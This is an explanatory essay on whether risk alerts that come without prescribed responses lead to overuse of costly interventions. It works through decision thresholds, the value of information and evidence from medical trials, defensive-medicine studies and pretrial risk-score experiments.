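# Alerts without prescribed responses and the overuse of costly interventions

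## Alerts, risk scores and prescribed responses

An alert is any signal from a monitor that marks a case as needing attention, such as a flag on a bank transfer, an alarm from a fetal heart monitor, or a risk score above a set level. Hospitals, courts, child protection agencies and banks use alerts, as do companies that monitor their AI systems for misuse. Some alerts come with a rule for who must do what and how soon, but many leave the recipient to work out the next step alone. When the options include a caesarean birth or an arrest, it is natural to worry that recipients will choose these interventions too often.

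*Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (Kappen, Moons and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial at a university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, of software that estimated each patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The software calculated the risk from seven facts, including the patient's age, sex, smoking habits and type of operation. It showed the estimate on screen throughout the procedure but gave no advice about what to do with it. The researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see the estimate or to work as usual, and analysed the 57 who each treated at least 50 patients, 11,613 patients in all. Anaesthetists who saw the estimate gave about twice as much preventive treatment, but 41% of their patients felt sick, vomited or needed a rescue drug within 24 hours, compared with 43% of the other patients, a difference small enough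 to be due to chance.

It is hard to tell whether giving twice the treatment for no visible gain was wasteful, though it looks that way. The same difficulty arises in decisions with much higher stakes than an unneeded dose of an anti-sickness drug. The questions are whether alerts without instructions lead people to take costly actions they should not take and, if so, whether instructions would help.

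### The vocabulary

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a bad outcome is in a given case. Someone turns the score into an alert by choosing a threshold and setting the monitor to signal whenever a score passes it. A prescribed response is a rule, set in advance, for who does what, and how soon, when a given kind of alert arrives. A bare alert is an alert with no prescribed response.

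A costly intervention is an action that does substantial harm or uses substantial resources when the alert is false. Caesarean births, hospital admissions and arrests all qualify. The Utrecht drugs barely qualify, although some can raise blood sugar or disturb the heart's rhythm in vulnerable patients.

The Utrecht screen displayed a risk figure for every patient but marked no level as worrying, so it showed a score, not an alert. Each anaesthetist had to decide what level called for treatment. When the anaesthetists joined the trial, the researchers asked them at what risk they would start preventive treatment. The median answer was 30% in both groups, but among those who were going to see the scores, the middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 50%. At a displayed risk of 35%, therefore, some of them had reason to treat and others did not.

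### How often an alert is true

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A person responding to an alert can't tell from these two figures alone how likely the alert is to be true. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, and it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all monitored cases that are bad.

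The most common score for predicting nausea after surgery, for example, has a sensitivity and specificity of around 65–70%, according to the review *Advances in the prevention and management of postoperative nausea and vomiting*. Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2015), in *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, give a base rate of about 30%, or 300 in every 1,000 patients. If sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, the score correctly flags 210 of those 300 and wrongly flags 210 of the other 700, so half the alerts are true.

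Suppose an equally good monitor looks for something that happens to one person in 100. Among 1,000 people, it flags 7 of the 10 true cases and 297 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its alerts are true, because there are far more harmless cases for it to get wrong. Hofmann (2025), in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, makes the same point about medical tests on people who were unlikely to be ill.

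Whether people should act on an alert depends on the action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which an intervention is worthwhile. This threshold can be very low if the intervention imposes little burden and the harm is grave, so a low positive predictive value does not by itself show that people should ignore the alert.

### Showing a risk and recommending an action

Medical researchers distinguish between risk scores that come with a suggested response and those that don't. Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, separated prediction rules from decision rules. An assistive prediction rule gives the clinician a probability and recommends nothing, while a directive decision rule suggests a further test or a treatment along with the score (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation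 of clinical prediction rules*). Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, give the Wells rule for deep vein clots as an example of an assistive tool and the Centor score for sore throats as an example of a directive one.

Cowley and colleagues state the assumption behind assistive tools, which is that accurate predictions will lead to better decisions. Kappen and colleagues' interviews with eight anaesthetists from the Utrecht trial give some reason to doubt this. Those who had seen the risk scores said that they used them but could not explain how. One had used the scores to decide on treatment for a while, then did so less, without knowing why. Doctors who had worked without the scores expected a displayed risk to serve mainly as a reminder. Eight interviews held after the trial cannot establish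 why the nausea rate did not change, but they make it plausible that doctors given only a number found it hard to weigh a patient's risk against the drugs' side effects in the middle of an operation.

The line between assistive and directive is not sharp, because prescription comes in degrees. An alert or score may come with no guidance, a vague standard such as an instruction to take appropriate steps, a specific recommendation that the recipient may decline, or a mandatory step, which software may carry out itself. The Utrecht trial was close to the vague standard. The hospital already had a protocol that fixed the dose and timing of each drug and a preferred order among them, and the researchers taught the doctors who saw the scores how well the various drugs worked. But nobody told these doctors whether to treat a patient at a given risk, or how many drugs to give.

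People who work with such tools disagree about how directive the tools should be. One Utrecht anaesthetist was happy with recommendations as long as they stayed optional. In *Acceptance of Automated Social Risk Scoring in the Emergency Department*, a study of software that predicts patients' social needs, clinicians and staff wanted the score to lead to referrals and other help, but they split over whether the software should make the referrals automatically. How directive a tool should be may also depend on the problem. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, a study of tools that warn of deteriorating patients, finds support for the view that software should not replace clinical judgement. It suggests that the Utrecht researchers may have come to favour directive tools because their problem called for giving effective drugs promptly.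 A tool can prescribe much less when nobody knows the right action.

A prescribed response does not have to restrain intervention. A rule that orders a caesarean at every alarm is also a prescribed response, though presumably a terrible one. A rule can also require a verification step, a cheap check after an alert and before a costly intervention, or specify when to do nothing. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, which specifies which injured ankles emergency doctors should X-ray, is a rule that restrains. According to Cowley and colleagues, doctors had been ordering many X-rays for ankles that most of them thought were unbroken, and the rule reduced the number of X-rays.

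### What can follow a bare alert

Suppose an anaesthetist sees on her screen that a patient has a 60% risk of nausea, with no advice on what to do. She may do nothing, because she is busy or because she has alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard alerts after receiving many that were false or unimportant. She may check the notes to see whether the patient was sick after an earlier operation, which takes a few seconds. She may give a drug that spares the patient a night of nausea. Or she may give dexamethasone, a steroid that is risky for diabetics, to a diabetic patient who would not have been sick anyway.

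A bare alert could lead to any of these outcomes, but its critics fear only the last. How often each one happens has to be measured, and could easily differ between an operating theatre and a police station. One alert can also change decisions in several directions at once. In Utrecht, the doctors who saw the scores gave more drugs to high-risk patients and fewer to low-risk patients than their colleagues did, which is roughly what a sensible designer would have wanted.

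### When more intervention is overuse

Hofmann quotes a standard definition by Chassin and Galvin, who describe overuse as medical services "for which the potential for harm exceeds the potential for benefit". Applied to alerts in general, overuse means costly interventions in cases where their expected harm exceeds their expected benefit. An intervention that proves unnecessary in hindsight is therefore not necessarily overuse. If half of all nausea alerts are false, then half of the patients who get a drug because of one did not need it, but giving it to all of them may still be right, since nobody could tell beforehand which patients needed it.

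Counting interventions does not show whether they are overused either. *Overuse in cancer care* classes intervention rates as an indirect measure, and warns that nobody has clearly shown that inappropriate use is higher where rates are higher. A hospital with many caesareans may have more difficult pregnancies than its neighbours, or the neighbours may be doing too few. Researchers can measure overuse more directly by looking for care that went against published recommendations. *Systemic overuse of health care in a commercially insured US population, 2010–2015* cites recent estimates that 14 to 25% of people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, experience at least one such event a year. But this method needs an accepted recommendation for comparison, and there is often none for a bare alert.

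The people involved are badly placed to notice overuse. When a doctor acts on a predicted risk and the bad outcome does not happen, the case looks the same whether the action worked or the alert was false. Hofmann describes a "popularity paradox" in which patients who received treatment they did not need believe that it saved them.

An alert causes overuse if it leads to additional costly interventions and these do more harm than good. To show this, a study has to compare groups of cases and count the interventions, the bad outcomes the alert is supposed to prevent, and the harm the interventions cause.

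By this test the Utrecht trial does not prove overuse. The researchers counted treatments and cases of nausea but did not actively look for side effects, so the harm from the additional drugs is unknown. The drugs may also have had some benefit, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio of nausea ran from 0.87 to 1.1, which is compatible with a modest reduction. The doctors may even have done too little. Kappen and colleagues note that even high-risk patients mostly received no more than two preventive treatments when more may have been indicated. When the same department later added a recommendation to the score, preventive treatment rose and this time nausea fell, as Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues found in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015). Cutting back on drugs just because their use had doubled in the first trial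 might well have made things worse.

Studies of a tool's accuracy don't show any of this. Reilly and Evans describe five levels of evidence for a rule. A rule can reach the third level by predicting well in varied settings, and only the top two levels require studies showing that using the rule improves decisions. Wallace and colleagues observe that very few rules have been studied in this way.

### Why the question needs three groups

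The claim is that alerts without prescribed responses cause overuse of costly interventions, and that they do so because the instructions are missing. Testing both parts requires a group with no alert, a group with an alert alone, and a group with the same alert and a prescribed response. Most studies have only two groups, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 in 100 women have a caesarean when there is no alert, 20 when there is a bare alert, and 15 when the alert comes with a prescribed response, and that mothers and babies are otherwise equally healthy in all three groups. A trial comparing the bare alert with no alert would find that caesareans doubled. It would not show whether instructions would have prevented this, because any alert might have the same effect. A trial comparing the two kinds of alert would find a quarter fewer caesareans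 with the prescribed response. The researchers might reasonably call that a success, without knowing that both groups were worse off than women with no alert. A trial comparing the prescribed response with no alert would find a rise from 10 to 15, but would not show whether the instructions had caused the rise or limited it.

Doctors in a trial's no-alert group still assess risk. The Utrecht doctors who saw no scores used their judgement and gave more treatment to patients at higher risk. A trial therefore measures what the alert adds to doctors' own judgement, which may be little if that judgement is already good.

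Such studies are scarce for practical reasons. A doctor who sees scores for some patients may learn from them and treat the rest differently, which weakens the comparison, so researchers prefer to randomise whole doctors or hospitals. This takes many more patients. The Utrecht team calculated that they would need 295 patients per group if they randomised by patient and 5,430 if they randomised by doctor. Health outcomes are also harder to study than changes in treatment. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, point out that a change in treatment is usually larger than the resulting change in health and quicker to observe, so a smaller study can detect it. We should therefore expect more evidence that alerts change what people do than evidence about whether anyone benefits.

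Wallace and colleagues recommend considering trials with several groups that get different levels of support around the same rule, and cite a study of pneumonia guidelines that tried three intensities. Taken together, the two Utrecht studies come close to the three-group design for comparing a displayed risk with a recommended action. In 2018 Kappen and colleagues believed theirs to be the first such comparison for a single model in a single setting. But the second study was not randomised; it compared the department before and after the recommendation appeared. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists who took part in it, 34 had also been in the first trial and had since received its results, which alone may have led them to prescribe more.

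## When acting on an alert is worth its cost

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Almost the same reasoning shows when the recipient of an alert should intervene. Combined with an earlier result about the value of information, it shows that an alert without a prescribed response cannot cause overuse by itself.

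### The action threshold

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being true. Intervening in a true case brings a net benefit B compared with leaving the case alone, and intervening in a false case does a net harm C. On average, then, intervening gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C/(C + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is harm.

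The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If the benefit in a true case is 50 times the harm in a false one, the recipient should intervene as long as there are fewer than 50 false alerts for every true one, which puts the threshold at 1/51, or about 2%. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill and needs quick action, with cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broader term "decision threshold" to include actions other than treatment, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care.

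B is easy to get wrong because many alerts concern an event that has not happened yet, and an intervention may prevent only some of these events while exposing everyone treated to its side effects. Take a hypothetical drug that prevents a quarter of all episodes of nausea and has side effects that are, on average, 5% as bad as an episode. For a patient who would otherwise have been sick, the net benefit is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 of an episode. For anyone else, the net harm is 0.05. The threshold is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. This equals the harm divided by the share of events prevented, which is the formula Djulbegovic and colleagues derive for such cases. They add a weight for how much a particular patient minds the harm. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much has a threshold of 40%, so two patients with the same risk score may rightly receive different treatment.

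Estimates of the threshold for treating tuberculosis can diverge widely. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews five studies of how likely the disease should be before doctors start treatment. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible explanation is that doctors regard the harm they cause through needless treatment as worse than the harm they allow by withholding treatment that was needed. If the calculations are right, these doctors would underuse treatment.

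### Intervening at every alert

Suppose a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity watches 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are true. It flags 90 of the true cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alerts are true. If B is 50 and C is 1, that is below the threshold of about 2% given above.

Intervening at every alert gains 90 × 50 = 4,500 and costs 9,999, a net loss of 5,499. Switching the monitor off would be better, even though it finds nine in ten true cases.

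If the monitor were slightly better, with a specificity of 99.6%, it would flag only about 4,000 harmless cases, and intervening at every alert would do more good than harm. The same would be true of the current monitor if there were 250 true cases in the million instead of 100. A hospital that copies another hospital's monitor and its policy of always intervening may therefore do more harm than good because its own patients are healthier.

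### Checking before intervening

Suppose the recipient now verifies each alert before intervening, for example by testing a drop of the baby's blood after an alarming heart trace. If the check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it confirms 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 500 of the 9,999 false ones. About 14% of the confirmed alerts are true, which is well above the threshold. The recipient misses nine true cases that she would have caught by always intervening, but avoids about 9,500 needless interventions.

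| Response to the alerts | True cases acted on | False cases acted on | Net result if checks are free | Net result if each check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervene every time | 90 | 9,999 | −5,499 | −5,499 |
| Check once, intervene if positive | 81 | 500 | +3,550 | +2,541 |
| Check positives again, intervene if both are positive | 73 | 25 | +3,620 | +2,553 |

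Checking all 10,089 alerts once is better than ignoring them if each check costs less than about 0.35 times the harm of a needless intervention. A second round of checks adds very little, and isn't worthwhile if each check costs more than about 0.12 times that harm.

Pauker and Kassirer added such a check to their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives the doctor three options divided by two thresholds. She should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test and let the result decide if it is between the two. At the lower threshold, a positive result is just enough to raise the probability to the action threshold. At the upper one, a negative result is just enough to lower it to the action threshold. Outside this range, testing is pointless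 because no result could change the decision.

For a free check with sensitivity s and specificity t, the formulas given by de Rooij and colleagues amount to:

- lower threshold = (1 − t)C / [(1 − t)C + sB]
- upper threshold = tC / [tC + (1 − s)B]

In the worked example, the two thresholds are about 0.11% and 16%. An alert that is true 0.9% of the time falls between them, so the right response is to check. Unflagged cases are even less likely to be true than the base rate of 0.01%, which is already below the lower threshold. Checking all million cases would be pointless even if it cost nothing, because only about 0.2% of the positive results would be true. The monitor is useful because it picks out the cases worth checking.

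If each check costs 0.1, the middle zone shrinks to between 0.33% and 14.3%. De Rooij and colleagues point out that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even when the probability lies between the two standard thresholds, particularly when it is just above the lower one.

The zones also change with the stakes. One study in their review gave clinicians hypothetical patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis, and inferred the thresholds from the clinicians' choices. For a stable patient in hospital with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the testing zone ran from about 8% to 97%. For an unstable patient, it ran from 0.08% to 23%. A single prescribed response at a probability of 50% would therefore be wrong for one of them, because the stable patient should be tested and the unstable one treated immediately.

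These formulas treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but many checks produce a number, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a positive result. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and that ignoring this makes testing look worthwhile in too few cases.

The example also assumes that the check clears false alerts as reliably as it clears other harmless cases. This may well be wrong. If the monitor and the check rely on the same faulty record, the check will tend to repeat the monitor's mistake. The check in the example could be much less accurate than assumed and still be better than ignoring the alerts, as long as it cleared about 60% of the false ones. But if it cleared none of them, the recipient would intervene in 9,999 harmless cases, each with a test result that seemed to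 justify the intervention.

### Monitoring day after day

So far the monitor has checked each case once, but many monitors run continuously, and even a low rate of false alarms then adds up. If a harmless case has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm on any given day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over a year it is about 97%.

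In the worked example, a monitor with a daily false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 260,000 harmless cases at least once in a month. Even if it eventually caught all 100 true cases, only about 0.04% of the flagged cases would be true, which is below the range where even a free check is worthwhile. Responding to the first alarm may therefore be sensible if the monitor runs once but terrible if it runs daily.

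Days are rarely independent, however. A patient with an unusual but harmless heartbeat may set off the alarm every day, while most patients never set it off. In the extreme case, the same 1% of harmless cases trigger a false alarm each day. The total over 30 days is still about 300,000 false alarms, but they come from 10,000 cases instead of 260,000. If each case's first alarm leads to an intervention, there are far fewer needless interventions.

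Dependence between days also makes repeated alarms less informative. Someone might wait for a second alarm the next day before intervening. If the days are independent, a harmless case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the alarm on both days, so the second alarm is strong evidence. If the same harmless cases set off the alarm every day, waiting removes no false alarms. The number of alarms is a poor guide to how worried the recipient should be unless she knows why they repeat.

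### Why a free alert should do no harm

In the worked example, a careful recipient with no way of checking the alerts would ignore all of them, because each has a 0.9% chance of being true and her threshold for acting is 2%. She would act as she would have without the monitor, so the alerts would be useless to her but would not lead to any needless interventions.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if information costs nothing, a person who updates her beliefs correctly and then chooses the best action can never expect to do worse by having it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. The argument works because the person can still do whatever she would have done without the information, and can also do something different for each possible result. Ahmed and Salow,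 in *Don’t Look Now*, compare her to a government choosing between tax regimes. A government that can pick the best regime for each state will do at least as well as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country.

David Blackwell had already answered the broader question of when one source of information is better than another for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source more informative than another if every pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the result that followed: everyone who reasons correctly will find the first source at least as good, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake, exactly when the second is a noisier version of the first. Blackwell proved this in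 1951 for situations with two possible states, such as an alert being either true or false. Having no alert is equivalent to having one and ignoring it, so a person who reasons correctly can never be better off without the alert.

Ahmed and Salow stress that information is "free" in this sense only if getting it takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunities, and does not change the events on which the outcome depends. Real alerts often fail these conditions. An alarm may frighten a patient, and spending one minute on each of the 10,089 alerts in the example would take 168 hours. Fright and lost time are burdens of the alert itself, though, not overuse of any intervention that might follow.

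Ahmed and Salow also describe a stranger exception. Someone looks at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and she can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on an even number and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look. The example works only if she can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence she has received, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. An ordinary alarm, which either sounds or does not, seems unlikely to fit this pattern.

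### What has to go wrong

If a free alert cannot hurt a person who uses it correctly, something else must cause overuse. One possible cause is that people misjudge probabilities, as the evidence in the next section suggests they sometimes do. In the worked example, overestimating the chance that an alert is true by a factor of just over two is enough to make the recipient conclude that she should always intervene. If she confuses the monitor's 99% specificity with a 99% chance that the alert is true, she overestimates that chance by a factor of more than 100.

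Overreacting to information is worse than underreacting. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, describes a person who should act only if a probability exceeds 60%. A signal raises it from 50% to about 56%, but she overreacts, takes it to be 62.5%, and acts at an expected loss that she would have avoided without the signal. A person who underreacts, by moving only part of the way from her old belief to the correct new one, may miss a chance to do better, but on average information never leaves her worse off than having none. If alert fatigue works like this, it wastes good alerts but does not make a monitor worse than no monitor. Excessive alarm can make a monitor much worse than none, and in Whitmeyer's account the losses have no upper limit.

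Another possible cause is that the person deciding faces different consequences from everyone else. She may expect trouble if she ignores an alert that turns out to be true, but none if she intervenes needlessly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as a private penalty for going against a recommendation and being wrong. If the penalty for wrongly failing to intervene is D, her threshold for intervening falls from C/(C + B) to C/(C + B + D). In the worked example, any penalty above about 61 brings the threshold below 0.9%. Intervening at every alert is then best for her, even though it does net harm overall and she has judged every probability correctly.

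This could easily happen with a bare alert because, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, a recipient may read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation to play safe. A prescribed response might help by making it easier to justify doing nothing. Their model also allows for a penalty for going against a recommendation by taking a needless precaution, which raises the threshold. But a prescribed response that recommends intervening would presumably make the problem worse.

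People can also check too often because of risks to themselves. In *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, DeKay and Asch (1998) added a doctor's risk of being sued to the three-zone model. They found that this risk often widens the range in which the doctor prefers to test, and widens it further if testing reduces the risk. Defensive testing turns out to help some patients, but it makes the expected outcome worse for every patient whose care it changes.

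The lack of a cheap check is a more complicated cause. It does not by itself lead a careful person to intervene when she should not, since she can always ignore the alert, but it can make many needless interventions reasonable. Suppose B is 200 instead of 50, which puts the threshold at about 0.5%. Without a check, the recipient should now intervene in all 10,089 cases, for a net gain of about 8,000. With a free check, she would intervene in about 580 and gain about 15,700. The roughly 9,500 additional interventions in false cases are not overuse as defined here, because each had a positive expected value given the options she had. Whoever installed the monitor could still have avoided them by providing a check.

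The response rule may also be at fault. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out that more information is guaranteed not to hurt only if someone chooses the best action afresh for each result. Under a fixed rule, better data can do harm. Suppose a hospital requires staff to intervene whenever the chance of a true case is above 0.5%, although the right threshold is 2%. Its old monitor has a specificity of 97%, so only about 0.3% of its alerts are true and nobody intervenes. The hospital then buys the monitor from the worked example, whose alerts are true 0.9% of the time. The rule now requires staff to intervene at every alert, which produces a net loss of 5,499, whereas the old monitor produced none.

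## Why people act too often on alerts, or ignore them

If an alert alone cannot make a careful person intervene too often, any overuse must have another cause. Researchers have studied several possible causes, but mostly in doctors deciding on ordinary tests and treatments, so applying their results to alerts takes some inference.

### Overestimating the chance of harm

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Because the disease is rare, someone with a positive result has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys reported in 1978 that doctors got this problem wrong, and doctors still do. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave it to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, most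 of them doctors. The median answer was 95%.

According to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians often confuse the chance that a positive result is true with the test's sensitivity. Here the sensitivity was 100%, so an answer of 95% suggests they used the specificity instead.

Doctors' mistakes on a puzzle may not show how they judge ordinary patients. Morgan and colleagues also described four such patients and asked how likely each was to have a particular disease, before a test and after its result. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the range supported by the evidence in brackets.

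| Suspected condition | Before the test | After a positive result | Would treat after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 99.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | not reported |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 78% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 71% |

Much of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. The starting estimate of 5% for breast cancer was about 20 times too high. Correctly updating that estimate after a positive mammogram would give between 41% and 63%, so the median answer of 50% was reasonable given the starting point. For the heart patient, a starting estimate of 10% should have risen to around 20%, so in that case the practitioners also gave the test far too much weight.

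It is less clear whether these overestimates lead to overtreatment. Nearly four in five respondents would have treated the heart patient after a positive result, when the true probability was at most 11%. This may not be excessive, because an action threshold can be lower than 11%, and Morgan and colleagues did not calculate thresholds. They note that doctors often give antibiotics appropriately when an infection is only moderately likely. In the urinary case, the patient had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Doctors now distinguish bacteria without symptoms from an infection, so respondents who used an older definition may not have misjudged the probability.

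The respondents were also answering a paper questionnaire with nothing at stake, and one remarked that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". About half were trainees, and many worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. But the general pattern does not seem to be limited to them. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found overestimates in all six scenarios.

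If recipients of alerts make the same mistake and badly misjudge how often alerts are true, whoever runs the monitor can remedy this without prescribing a response, by telling them the actual rate.

### Fearing blame for a missed case

A doctor will probably hear about sending home a patient with a heart attack, but probably not about ordering a needless scan. The imbalance is similar for obstetricians who fear lawsuits over births, judges who fear releasing someone who reoffends, and banks that fear fines for failing to report crime.

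Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice to avoid legal trouble. Doctors' own accounts give little idea of how much it matters. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* cites estimates of the share of physicians who practise it that range from 6.7% to 99.8% across countries.

A better method is to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot, and the US military health system makes this possible. Active-duty personnel cannot sue for malpractice if active-duty doctors treat them at a military hospital, but they can if they go to a civilian one. Their dependants and retired personnel can sue in either place.

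Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how much care doctors provide because of the threat of lawsuits. Because military and civilian hospitals may differ in other ways, they compared the difference in care between the two for active-duty patients with the difference for patients who could sue in both. If, say, military hospitals gave active-duty patients 8% less care than civilian hospitals did, and gave other patients 3% less, the estimated effect of immunity would be the remaining 5 percentage points. They also studied closures of hospitals on military bases, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian care, where they could sue.

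*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. By either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. The trade publication RevCycleIntelligence adds that the effect was stronger in states that do not cap damages for non-economic losses, as one would expect if lawsuits were the cause.

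Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lower level of care, which suggests that the additional care other patients received did them little good. This comes close to showing overuse, but active-duty personnel are healthier than the general population, so any harm from doing less might be too small to detect. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be on a salary, and doctors who are paid for each test might respond differently to the threat of a lawsuit.

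A 5% effect is modest for something people often blame for the high cost of American medicine. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, one of the researchers also called the impact on US health spending limited.

The study may understate how much blame matters, because it measures only the effect of lawsuits. A military doctor who misses a cancer still has to face the patient, her superiors and her own conscience. A European review cited in the Ethiopian study also lists fear of missing a severe illness and fear of bad publicity as motives for defensive medicine.

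An alert would probably make the fear worse by leaving a record that someone received a warning. Frakes and Gruber studied ordinary hospital care, so we can't infer the size of this additional effect from their 5% figure.

### Giving more weight to risk

Seeing a risk score may also change how much people care about risk compared with other things. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must weigh the risk of a missed court date or a new crime against the defendant's liberty. If her screen shows only the risk, she may give liberty less thought than she otherwise would.

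Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the American public. About half read short profiles of criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the others read short profiles of applicants for government home improvement loans. Some participants also saw a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, or that the applicant would default. The estimate was a percentage in steps of ten, with no suggested decision.

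Seeing the score may change both people's estimate of the risk and the weight they give it, so comparing the decisions of people who did and did not see it cannot separate the two effects. Green and Chen asked about a quarter of the participants only for estimates and the rest only for decisions, because asking everyone for an estimate first would have drawn their attention to risk and spoiled the experiment. They assumed that the people making decisions perceived the same risks, on average, as the people making estimates about the same cases.

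For the loans, seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. Yet they rejected applications about as often, 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When participants estimated the risk at 30%, they rejected about 9% of applicants if they had not seen the score and 19% if they had.

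Green and Chen report that the increased caution reduced government aid by 8.3%. This figure is the percentage-point difference between two simulated loan rejection rates, not an observed fall in lending. The simulated rate was 23.2% with the change in caution, and would have been 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates and not their tolerance of risk.

For the defendants, participants who saw the score chose detention slightly less often, in 42.1% of cases compared with 44.5%. The score also made their decisions depend more on estimated risk, reducing the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a risk of 30% and increasing it by 8.7 points at 60%. The gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points.

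Detentions fell and loan rejections barely changed in the experiment, so it offers little support for the claim that a score by itself leads people to use costly interventions more often. It does suggest that better estimates may not lead to the decisions one would expect. This weakens the case for relying on information alone to correct people's misjudged probabilities.

The loan result may also have a less interesting explanation. Participants who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score, while those who made decisions received a flat $3. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, their own sense of the risk may have fallen by less than 14 points, and they would have been less cautious than they appeared. Or they may have rejected roughly the worst fifth of applicants regardless of the numbers, so that lower estimates across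 the board made no difference. Green and Chen rule out some other explanations, such as that the score merely made people more confident in their estimates.

Real judges and loan officers may behave differently from people who decide 30 cases online in about 20 minutes. Green and Chen argue that the results may carry over, since judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases as other people. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 83 law students who saw a risk score gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. That experiment could not show whether the score had changed the students' estimates or their priorities.

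People may find it hard to correct for such a shift because they don't notice it. Participants who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, even though they seemed to give risk more weight. A prescribed response might help, since whoever writes it has to decide beforehand how much risk to accept for the sake of liberty or affordable housing.

### Having only costly options

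Participants in the pretrial experiment could only release a defendant or detain him. Green and Chen note that American courts can also release people on conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring. If the only choices are freedom and jail, someone who is moderately worried about a defendant has no moderate response, and she may choose jail to end the uncertainty.

This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have kept the alert the same and varied the options. Green and Chen gave everyone the same two choices, so their results can't show what adding a third would have done.

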